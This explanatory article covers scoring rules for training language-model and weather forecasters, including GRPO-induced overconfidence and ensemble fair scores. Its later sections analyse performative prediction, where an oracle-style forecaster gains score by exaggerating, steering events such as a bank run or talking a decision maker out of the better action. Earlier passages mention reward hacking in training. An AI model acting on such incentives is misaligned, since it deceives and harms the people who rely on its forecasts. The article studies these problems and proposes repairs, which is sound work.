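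Other researchers keep the choice between answering and abstaining but make the confidence threshold for answering adjustable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, so a user who weighs errors differently generally needs a retrained model. It proposes training with explicit confidence targets instead, and reports that this largely preserves the model's general abilities, with calibration comparable to other methods. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt, with instructions to be humble and truthful. This avoids the expense of retraining, but the model has to act sensibly on the payoffs, and the tests with stated penalties suggest that this is difficult for current models.

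A sound reward formula can still produce bad results in training. *UCPO*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that existing training methods with rewards for uncertainty can lead to overconfidence and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. It attributes these failures partly to how the training procedure normalizes rewards before using them to update the model.

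## Training a model on its forecasting score

A developer can train a language model to forecast by using questions whose outcomes are already known. The model sees a question and only the information from before the event, such as news articles published a month before an election. Reinforcement learning then repeats three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times. Its forecasts differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
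2. A scoring rule turns each forecast and the outcome into a reward.
3. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that forecasts with better rewards than the rest of the group become likelier, and the others less likely.

A forecast of 100% earns the highest reward on every question that resolves "yes", so a model learns to forecast 70% only if it sees many questions that look alike to it and 30% of them resolve "no". If it sees the same questions repeatedly, it can memorize the outcomes instead. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting.

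### Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the model more likely to give a forecast if the result is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Subtracting the group's average score from each forecast's score preserves the scoring rule's incentive. A forecast's advantage is the amount by which its expected score exceeds the model's average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that, in a group of G forecasts, the signal after subtraction averages (G − 1)/G times the advantage. With four forecasts, the average signal is three quarters of the advantage and has the same sign.

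Dividing by the standard deviation can destroy the incentive, and a group of two forecasts shows how. Let the forecasts be a and b, with b the higher, and let m be their midpoint. If the event has a true probability of p and the reward is the negative Brier score, the expected signal for the higher forecast after subtracting the average is

(b − a)(p − m)

Training reinforces the higher of two forecasts only if their midpoint is below the true probability, p. When both forecasts are too high, training reinforces the lower one, which moves the model back towards p.

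With only two rewards, each lies exactly one standard deviation from their average. After the division, the signal is therefore always +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the other, however small the difference between them. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model has sampled forecasts of 80% and 90%:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
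| Reward for reporting 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Reward for reporting 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Signal for 90%, average subtracted | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.015 |
| Signal for 90%, also divided | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The 90% report has the worse expected score, but after the division, training makes that report more likely. The expected signal for the higher forecast is 2p − 1, which doesn't depend on the forecasts. Any belief p above 50% therefore pushes the model towards 100%, just as absolute error does. Changing to another strictly proper rule doesn't help, because the higher forecast still scores better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't.

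Larger groups keep some information about the size of the errors, but dividing by the standard deviation still gives the two outcomes different weights, because the rewards have one standard deviation if the event happens and another if it doesn't. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with large groups the model trains towards a probability whose odds are the honest odds multiplied by the standard deviation after a "no" and divided by the standard deviation after a "yes". Questions that close early distort forecasts in the same way, because their weight also depends on the outcome.

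If the sampled forecasts cluster around r, that ratio is close to r/(1 − r) for any smooth, strictly proper rule. So:

target odds = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r)

Suppose the true probability is 70% and the forecasts cluster around 70%, as they should. The target is then 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target is 93%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. This happens because high forecasts receive large, widely varying penalties when the answer is "no", and the division shrinks those penalties the most. Bereket and Leskovec found the same feedback in simulations. Bias was almost absent while forecasts were spread evenly over the scale, appeared as they concentrated around the true probability, and grew as they became more extreme.

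With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion isn't always towards overconfidence. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and rewards vary twice as much when the first candidate wins as when either of the others does. Dividing the rewards by their spread halves the relative weight of the first candidate's wins, so training pushes the forecast towards 33%, 40% and 27%, which wrongly makes the second candidate the most likely winner.

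### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on simulated data. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own true frequency of "yes", and trained a minimal model to choose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, using the log score as the reward. After training with standard GRPO, the model reported 99% for every category with a true frequency above 50% and 1% for every category below it.

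They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a real biology experiment. For each question, the model made four forecasts of the chance that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The table includes RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the others, without dividing the difference. The ranking measure is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case.

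| Training method | Simulation: ECE | Simulation: ranking | Biology: ECE | Biology: ranking | Biology: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |

A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. But the comparison may exaggerate the harm in ordinary practice. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the standard GRPO model at the training step that was best for the other methods, after the model's own validation reward had started to fall. They wanted to see where the method would end up, but a developer would probably have stopped sooner. They also trained only on the log score and examined the Brier score only in simulations of the training signal.

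Turtel and colleagues had seen a similar effect with a Brier reward on their Polymarket questions. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be right, but some of these contradicted the model's own reasoning. In one answer it wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something".

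Removing the division caused some answers to switch between Chinese and English or break down into gibberish, so the developers added penalties for such text. The division keeps the size of the updates steady from one question to the next. Turtel and colleagues note that removing it is less risky with the Brier score than with most rewards, because a single Brier penalty can't exceed 1.

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct test on real forecasts. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, to search a news archive and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them on several dates before the outcome. They trained it with and without the division, under both the Brier score and the log score. In all their runs, the division made both scores worse as training went on but had no significant effect on how often the model's top-ranked outcome was correct. The scores worsened mostly in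 reliability rather than resolution, and the forecasts became too extreme. Unlike the Brier reward, their log reward needs a cap on the penalty for very low probabilities, which makes it slightly improper, as they acknowledge.

Training on the Brier reward without the division reduced the Brier score of Ye and colleagues' main model from 0.731 to 0.626 on new questions (on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2). When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 better. When the same model read the articles each had found, the trained model's articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training therefore helped mainly by improving how the model turned evidence into probabilities. A scoring rule can also reward better research, but it combines both skills into a single score.

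### Five proper rules compared

The true probability is the best report under every proper rule, but the rules differ in how strongly they push a model towards it. If the sampled forecasts cluster around r and the true probability is p, the expected reward changes with r at a rate of w(r) × (p − r), where w(r) is the weight the rule gives to the decision threshold at r. The next table shows this rate for two cases in which the forecasts are four percentage points too high. A more negative number means a stronger push downward.

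| Rule | True chance 1%, forecasts near 5% | True chance 46%, forecasts near 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | −0.84 | −0.16 |
| Brier | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Spherical | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.000001 | −0.13 |

The spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by the square root of r² + (1 − r)². The beta rules belong to the two-parameter family described earlier. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near 50%. All five rules are strictly proper, but over a short training run, Beta(8,8) does almost nothing to correct a forecast of 5% for a 1% risk.

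Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B under each of these rules. They changed only the reward between runs. Each run used 7,076 yes/no questions based on news from July 2024 to January 2026 and lasted 200 training steps. The model made a group of eight forecasts for each question. The researchers subtracted the group's average reward from each forecast's reward but didn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards.

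They also left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model, because it changes which forecast earns the most reward. As a simplified example, suppose the original model's forecasts form a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the true probability is 70%. With a Brier reward and a penalty weight of 0.005, the set of forecasts with the highest reward after the penalty averages 66%. The penalty can keep a model's language stable, but it also holds the forecasts close to the original ones.

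The test used 965 more questions, with five forecasts for each. The correct answer was "yes" for 28.5% of the questions, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204 and a log score of −0.598.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
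| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by more than the random choice of test questions would explain, although the evidence was weaker for Beta(8,8). That reward also gave by far the worst calibration and barely improved the log score, which is consistent with the weak signal it gives for unlikely events.

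Training a model on a scoring rule didn't reliably produce the best score under that rule. The models trained on the log and Brier scores each ranked first on their own score, but the spherical and Beta(2,8) models ranked third on theirs, and the Beta(8,8) model ranked last of the five trained models on its own. The log-trained model's lead also depended on the evaluation method. The Beta(2,8) model had the best log score when the researchers used one forecast per question, and the Brier-trained model did when they used the median of five.

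### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from changes in bias, information and noise. Bias means the forecasts are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of their variation that follows the outcomes, and noise is the part that doesn't. The next table gives each source's contribution to the improvement as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. A negative number means training made that source of error worse.

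| Reward in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

For every rule except Beta(8,8), most of the gain came from correcting the general level of the forecasts. The log-trained and Brier-trained models had almost the same total gain, but the log-trained model's forecasts became steadier, while the Brier-trained model's became better informed. Someone who acts on a single forecast needs it to be steady. Averaging many forecasts removes some of the noise, so someone who does that benefits more from the extra information. The researchers suggest combining models trained under different rules, but they haven't tested this.

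Each result in the two tables comes from a single training run, and another run with different random choices could have changed the order. The researchers checked this only for the log and Brier rewards, with three runs each. The Brier-trained models' small lead on the Brier score disappeared. They averaged 0.1662, against 0.1651 for the log-trained models, and the runs within each group differed by more than the gap between those averages. All three log-trained models did better on the log score than any of the Brier-trained ones, though this would happen by chance one time in 20. The Brier-trained models' forecasts still contained more information and more noise. On average, the two groups were equally good at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, as one would expect if the extra information and noise roughly cancelled out.

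The experiment supports the claim that proper rules can produce different forecasters when training is limited. It can't show which rule is best, because it covers one model and one dataset, and the researchers didn't tune the settings for each rule. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the spherical one, so the amount of computation varied too. The results also don't show that any model gave forecasts that differed from its own estimates. A poor forecast after 200 steps may only mean that the model needed more training.

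Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company has an interest in showing that training on such questions works. This matters more for the improvement over the original model than for the comparison between rules, because all five trained models used the same data. To choose a rule on evidence, a developer should repeat the training several times for each candidate and compare the results on the score that matters to users.

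### Scoring a group of weather forecasts

The experiments so far scored each forecast separately, but weather services often score a group of forecasts together. They run a model many times, starting from slightly different conditions or adding random variation, and call the results an ensemble. If 35 of 50 runs produce rain, the forecast is a 70% chance of rain.

A small ensemble gives an unreliable estimate of the model's own probability, and this changes the best report. Suppose each of M runs independently produces rain with probability q, while the true probability is p. If the evaluator applies the Brier score to the share of rainy runs, its expected value is

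(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/M

The last term is the penalty for chance variation in the number of rainy runs. It is largest when q is 50%, so a model can reduce it by moving q towards 0 or 100%. The same penalty would apply to a language model if a developer asked it a yes/no question ten times and trained it on the Brier score of the share of "yes" answers.

For quantities such as temperature, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every threshold (above 10°C, above 11°C and so on). A lower score is better. The CRPS equals the average distance between a model run and the observed value, minus half the average distance between two independent runs. The first term rewards accuracy, and subtracting the second discourages the model from bunching its runs together.

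The usual estimate of the second part compares each run with every run, including itself. A run's distance from itself is zero, so these pairs lower the average and give the model too little credit for spread. If two runs predict 18°C and 22°C, the distance between them is 4°C, but the usual estimate averages over four pairs, two of which have a distance of zero, and gives 2°C. The model can then improve its expected score by making its runs too similar. The next table shows the best report for each size of ensemble. The last column assumes that temperatures follow a bell curve and that the model's average is correct.

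| Runs | Best probability of rain when the true chance is 70% | Best spread of temperatures, as a share of the true spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 38% |
| 4 | 77% | 63% |
| 10 | 72% | 83% |
| 50 | 70.4% | 96% |

Statisticians call the corrected versions "fair" scores, which Ferro helped to introduce. The fair CRPS leaves out comparisons of a run with itself. The fair Brier score subtracts an estimate of the last term in the formula above. Under both scores, the true distribution is the best one to draw from for any ensemble of two or more runs. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair scores so that readers can compare ensembles of different sizes.

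The direction of the error depends on the scoring rule. According to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), Ferro found that the uncorrected CRPS favours ensembles with too little spread, but the log score favours those with too much. To use the log score, the evaluator must fit a curve to the runs. If a few runs happen to fall close together, the curve is too narrow and may give the observed value almost no probability, so extra spread protects against a severe penalty.

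### Fair scores in training

The correction matters most in training, where large ensembles take a lot of computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained its AI model AIFS-CRPS with ensembles of four runs, or two for the higher-resolution version. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) explain in *AIFS-CRPS* why they didn't use the fair score alone. If every run but one matches the observed value exactly, the last run can take any value without affecting the score. With two runs and an observed temperature of 21°C, predictions of 21°C and 60°C get a perfect score of zero. Such exact matches are more likely in training, because developers round numbers heavily to save computation.

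Lang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of 95% fair score and 5% uncorrected score. Under the table's assumptions, the spread that scores best with this mixture is 95% of the true spread with two runs and 98% with four, so the mixture loses little of the correction.

The resulting model outscored ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most measures of the upper air, typically by 5–20%, though it did worse in the stratosphere. It also avoided a fault of earlier AI weather models, which were trained to minimize the squared error of a single forecast and produced blurrier maps the further ahead they predicted. Squared error penalizes a misplaced storm both where the forecast puts it and where it actually occurs, so a smooth map has a lower expected error when the storm's location is uncertain.

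The spread of AIFS-CRPS forecasts was too wide for some variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues think this was due to the model's initial conditions rather than the scoring. ECMWF had designed the variations in those conditions for its physics-based system, which needs more variation than AIFS-CRPS does. Early tests with smaller variations gave better results.

Fair scores are limited because their correction assumes that the runs are independent once the starting conditions are known. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (Roberts, 2026) shows the effect of a program that adjusts the runs using information from all of them. In the paper's simplest example, the program can rescale the ensemble's average and each run's distance from that average. The original forecasts are already reliable, so the program should leave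 them unchanged.

According to Roberts's formulas, getting the best fair score requires a different adjustment. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather vary equally, the program should multiply each run's distance from the average by 1.23 with ten runs and by 2.4 with three. The adjusted runs all depend on the same average, so the fair score rewards them too much for being far apart. In this example, the uncorrected score distorts the forecasts less because it leaves the spread consistent with the error of the ensemble's average, although the individual runs vary too little from one occasion to another.

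Roberts found the same problem in a neural network that corrects real ECMWF forecasts and lets the runs exchange information. Its fair score improved partly because the spread had become too wide. He then built a version that corrects each run separately, using the whole sequence of weeks in that run. Its forecasts were about as reliable as the original ones, or more so, whether he trained it with three runs or nine and whether he applied it to nine or 100. The drawback is that the network has no access to the ensemble's average or spread, so it has to learn indirectly how to correct them.

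## Forecasts that influence what happens

People may act on a forecast that is published before the event. For example, a forecast that a crowdfunding campaign will probably succeed can attract backers, and a warning of heavy traffic can send drivers another way. A forecast is *performative* if publishing it changes the probability of the event. The forecasts a model makes while training on past events can't be performative, because those events have already happened.

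The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty doesn't cover such forecasts, because it treats the event's probability p as fixed while the forecaster compares possible reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy stated this assumption openly in a 1956 paper and that most later work on scoring rules has kept it. If the report does affect the event, p becomes a function of the report, f(r), and the expected score is

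(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r))

The squared term still penalizes inaccuracy. The other term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can now reduce that term by making the event more predictable.

Suppose a report of r gives the crowdfunding campaign a 0.3 + 0.5r chance of succeeding. A forecast is *self-consistent* if the event has the reported probability after people have seen the report. Here the only self-consistent forecast is 60%, because r = 0.3 + 0.5r only when r = 0.6.

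| Report | Chance of success after the report | Penalty for inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Reporting 100% gives the forecaster the best average score, even though the forecaster knows that the campaign will then fail one time in five. The forecaster's only gain from exaggerating is a better score.

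### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out how far this can go. Let s be the forecaster's influence, the number of percentage points by which the event becomes likelier when the report rises by one point. Setting the slope of the expected Brier score to zero gives

r − f(r) = s × (r − 0.5)

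The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the report is exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, strictly proper rules. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report has zero probability of being self-consistent, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. The problem arises even when the world dampens the forecast's effect, so that s is below one and there is only one self-consistent forecast.

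The next table keeps the self-consistent forecast at 60% and varies the influence.

| Influence (s) | Best report | Chance of the event after it | Error in the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 1.1 points |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 5.3 points |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 8 points |

The error shrinks again at high levels of influence because the event's probability follows the report so closely that even an extreme forecast ends up nearly correct. An evaluator who checked calibration would find the forecaster with an influence of 0.8 more accurate than the one with 0.5, even though the first had moved the event's probability further, from 60% to 92%.

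For a yes/no event and the Brier score, the error of the best report is at most s/2, where s is the forecast's influence. With an influence of 0.5, the limit is 25 percentage points, and the error can come close to it. For example, if the self-consistent forecast is 51%, the best report is 100%, but the event then has a 75.5% chance, so the error is 24.5 points. If the influence is below one, the best report is also within s/(2(1 − s)) of the self-consistent forecast. These limits are reassuring for forecasts that few people read. If moving a report from 0 to 100% would change the event's probability by only one percentage point, the best report is off by at most half a point.

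A forecast can also make its event less likely, as a traffic warning does. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.5r when the forecast is r. The self-consistent forecast is again 60%, but the report with the best expected score is 57.5%, which makes the chance of a jam about 61%. The distortion is much smaller than in the crowdfunding example, because the forecaster can't make the jam more certain by predicting it more confidently.

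Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The strength of the influence predicted the error only weakly, and the location of the self-consistent forecast mattered more. The random responses weren't modelled on any real audience, so the average is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

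### Choosing between futures

The reward for predictability causes a separate problem when several forecasts are self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Customers who read that a run is likely withdraw their money, which makes it likelier. In their formula, the chance of a run after a report of r is

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

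The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts would prove accurate. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. A forecaster that considers only accurate forecasts therefore has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance, and it prefers either to 60%. Under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the probability if higher scores are better, so the best-scoring accurate forecast is always the highest or the lowest one available.

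The bank is worse off if the forecaster can also give inaccurate forecasts. A report of 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.054. The lowest expected score the forecaster can get while keeping the customers calm is about 0.078, by reporting roughly 3%. The report with the best score therefore makes a run likely. It scores better because the bank's failure is more predictable than its survival, although the formula doesn't reward failure itself.

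Accuracy alone is therefore too weak a standard for a forecaster with this much influence, because the newspaper could require a self-consistent forecast and still get the one that makes the bank fail.

### Repairing the scoring rule

For yes/no events, a different proper rule can make the inaccuracy as small as the evaluator likes. Let G(r) be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports r for an event it can't affect, with higher scores better. Let w(r) be the rule's weight at r, which determines how heavily it penalizes errors near that probability. The best report then satisfies

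r − f(r) = s × G′(r)/w(r)

where G′ is the slope of G. Under the Brier score this gives the earlier formula. Oesterheld and colleagues choose an exponential function, G(r) = e^(kr), for which G′(r)/w(r) is 1/k at every probability. With k set to 50 and an influence of at most 0.5, the report is never off by more than one percentage point. In the crowdfunding example the best report becomes 62%, and the campaign then has a 61% chance.

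This guarantee requires a very uneven scoring rule. With k at 50, the rule penalizes a small error near 67% more than 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A model with limited capacity would learn to forecast well in one part of the scale and poorly in another, and the rule would not be a sensible way to pay a human expert. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee is uneven in the same way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

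The exponential rule also doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing which outcome to bring about. The expected score for an honest report rises with the event's probability, so in the bank example a run gives the higher expected score. Replacing r with 1 − r in the rule reverses this and rewards the calm week. A designer who knows which outcome is better could pick the rule that rewards it, but the forecaster would still have a reason to bring about a particular outcome.

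With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For any rule, the world could respond to forecasts in a way that makes the best report inaccurate, and when the forecast's influence is small, the error is at least roughly proportional to it. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes/no forecasts, and a simple class of rules then removes the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues point out, however, that Chan's model covers only particular forms of influence.

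### Forecasts for each possible response

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. A wave then occurs exactly when the forecast is 50% or lower. If the government's response changed smoothly with the forecast, some forecast would have to match the resulting chance of a wave, but here the response jumps at 50%.

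Boeken and colleagues propose asking for a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability for each way people might respond. The forecaster reports a 0% chance of a wave with distancing and a 100% chance without it. Both numbers are right whatever the government decides. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed responses, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. If worried readers stay at home without waiting for the government, a forecast conditional on government policy alone is still performative, and the forecaster would have to condition on the readers' behaviour too. Boeken and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows only which things can affect which can be certain that an accurate conditional forecast exists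 if and only if both assumptions hold. They acknowledge that these assumptions may be hard to justify in practice.

The evaluator sees only one response and one outcome, so an ordinary scoring rule can score only the forecast for the response that occurred. This gives forecasters a new way to gain from misreporting. If traffic on one road is hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam there. Drivers then take a road where traffic is easier to predict, and nobody tests the false forecast.

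### Talking down the better action

The same problem affects any adviser whose forecasts guide a choice. Suppose a decision maker must choose between action A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and action B, which succeeds 5% of the time, and takes the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 4% for A and 5% for B, the decision maker chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The evaluator scores only the forecast for B, which is perfectly accurate, but the chance of success has dropped from 60% to 5%.

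A slightly different decision maker can make even the scored forecast wrong. Suppose it tries B only if the forecast for B is at least 10%, and otherwise takes A. The forecaster then does better by reporting 10% for B, which has an expected score of 0.05, than by reporting the honest 5%, which leads to A and a score of 0.24 (lower is better). Boeken and colleagues generalize this into an impossibility result. If the evaluator knows nothing about how people respond to the forecasts, no useful scoring rule of the ordinary kind can guarantee an accurate forecast even for the response that occurs, although an accurate conditional forecast exists.

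*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with showing that the problem is unavoidable when a decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an action that nobody will take.

Decision markets have a related weakness. Experts in these markets take turns revising the forecasts for each action, and each earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed cancelling the rewards for any action that the decision maker doesn't take. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%. An expert believes that A's chance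 is 70% and B's is 80%. If she corrects only A's figure, the manager still hires B and she earns nothing. If she also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, she collects her reward for the correction, and the market cancels any penalty for her lie about B. The expert therefore wants the manager to take the action whose forecast she can improve most, which isn't necessarily the most predictable one.

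### Choosing at random

The remedy that Chen and colleagues developed is to give every action some chance and to divide the score by the chance of the action that the decision maker takes. Suppose the decision maker takes the action that looks better with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%. When it takes the unlikely action, it multiplies the forecaster's score by 100. Each action's rarity and its multiplier cancel, so the expected total is

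0.99 × (score for one action)/0.99 + 0.01 × (score for the other)/0.01

which is just the sum of the two expected scores. The forecaster can't improve this total by changing which action looks better. With honest reports for A and B it is 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Reporting 4% for A raises it to 0.601, because the error of 56 percentage points now costs the full 0.56² in expectation, however rarely the decision maker takes A.

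Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the less likely questions count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. They prove that in decision markets, honest forecasts are strictly best only if every action has some chance of being chosen. With a single forecaster, there are minor exceptions, which they think are unlikely to be useful.

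This requires the decision maker to sometimes take an action it expects to be worse. With a 1% chance of taking B, the overall chance of success falls only from 60% to 59.45%, which may be acceptable in exchange for reliable advice. But even a 1% chance would be clearly unreasonable if B were a dangerous operation.

Choosing the worse action less often reduces the expected loss but makes the scores more erratic. An honest forecaster in this example usually gets a penalty of about 0.16 or 0.36, depending on whether A succeeds. If the decision maker has a 1% chance of choosing B, does choose it, and B succeeds, the penalty is 0.95² × 100, or about 90. If the chance of choosing B were 0.1%, the penalty would be about 900. As the chance approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit. A decision maker with a fixed budget can therefore calculate the smallest chance to give each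 action. If the unweighted payment for an action could be as much as $10 and the budget is $1,000, that action needs a chance of at least 1%.

The forecaster also has to believe that the decision maker will carry out whichever action is randomly chosen. Chen and colleagues concede that the manager in their example would have to be willing to hire the slower developer, which they call "simply not credible behavior". The decision maker can look at the final forecasts before setting the probabilities, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. The method suits organizations that already assign actions at random, such as a website that tests several designs on its visitors. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) cites the erratic rewards and large worst-case losses as reasons to replace random choice with proxy forecasts.

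### Rewarding the result

A decision maker who mainly wants good advice can avoid randomizing by giving the adviser a stake in the outcome. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single expert a share of the profit and asking which action to take. The expert does best by recommending the action with the highest expected profit, so the decision maker can always follow the recommendation. But this reward on its own gives the expert no reason to state an accurate probability of success.

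Boeken and colleagues add that reason back in a small dose. Their reward is the decision maker's own payoff plus a proper score for the chosen action's forecast, with a weight below the smallest gap between any two actions' expected payoffs. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the gap between A and B is 0.55, so a weight of 0.5 is safe. Taking one minus the Brier score as the proper score, the expected rewards are:

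- honest reports, so that the decision maker takes A: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.98
- talking A down, so that it takes B: 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9525 = 0.53

The forecaster now has an incentive to get the decision maker to take A and to report A's chance accurately. With a weight of 3, the incentive would favor B again.

The guarantee holds only if the decision maker reliably takes the action with the best expected payoff according to the forecasts, the forecasts affect the outcome only through that action, and the designer knows a lower limit on the gap. If two actions may be almost equally good, the weight has to be tiny, which makes the reward for accuracy tiny too. The forecaster can still report anything below 60% for B. When the decision maker never takes the worse action, no scoring rule can make an accurate forecast for it strictly best, so the forecast isn't a reliable guide to how good the fallback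 is.

This repair also changes the kind of system the developer is building. Oesterheld and colleagues studied the subject because of proposals for "oracle" AI, which would make predictions without pursuing goals in the world. A system rewarded with a share of the result does have such a goal, so the decision maker has to be confident that the reward measures what they want.

### Removing the reward for predictability

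Boeken and colleagues' other repair leaves the payoff out and goes back to the two terms of the expected Brier score. It tries to score only the inaccuracy, (r − f(r))². One outcome isn't enough to estimate this, but several outcomes that follow the same forecast are. If n outcomes follow a report of r and the event happens in a share q of them, the estimate is

(q − r)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

The subtraction removes the part of the squared gap that is due to chance, so on average the estimate equals the true inaccuracy. If a website shows the same forecast for ten similar crowdfunding campaigns, a forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of zero and a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.04. The ordinary Brier score favored the 100% forecast, which scored 0.20, over the 60% forecast, which scored 0.24. As the discussion of question difficulty showed, comparing a Brier score with r(1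 − r), the score that the report implies, is improper. This estimate avoids that problem because it measures unpredictability from the outcomes.

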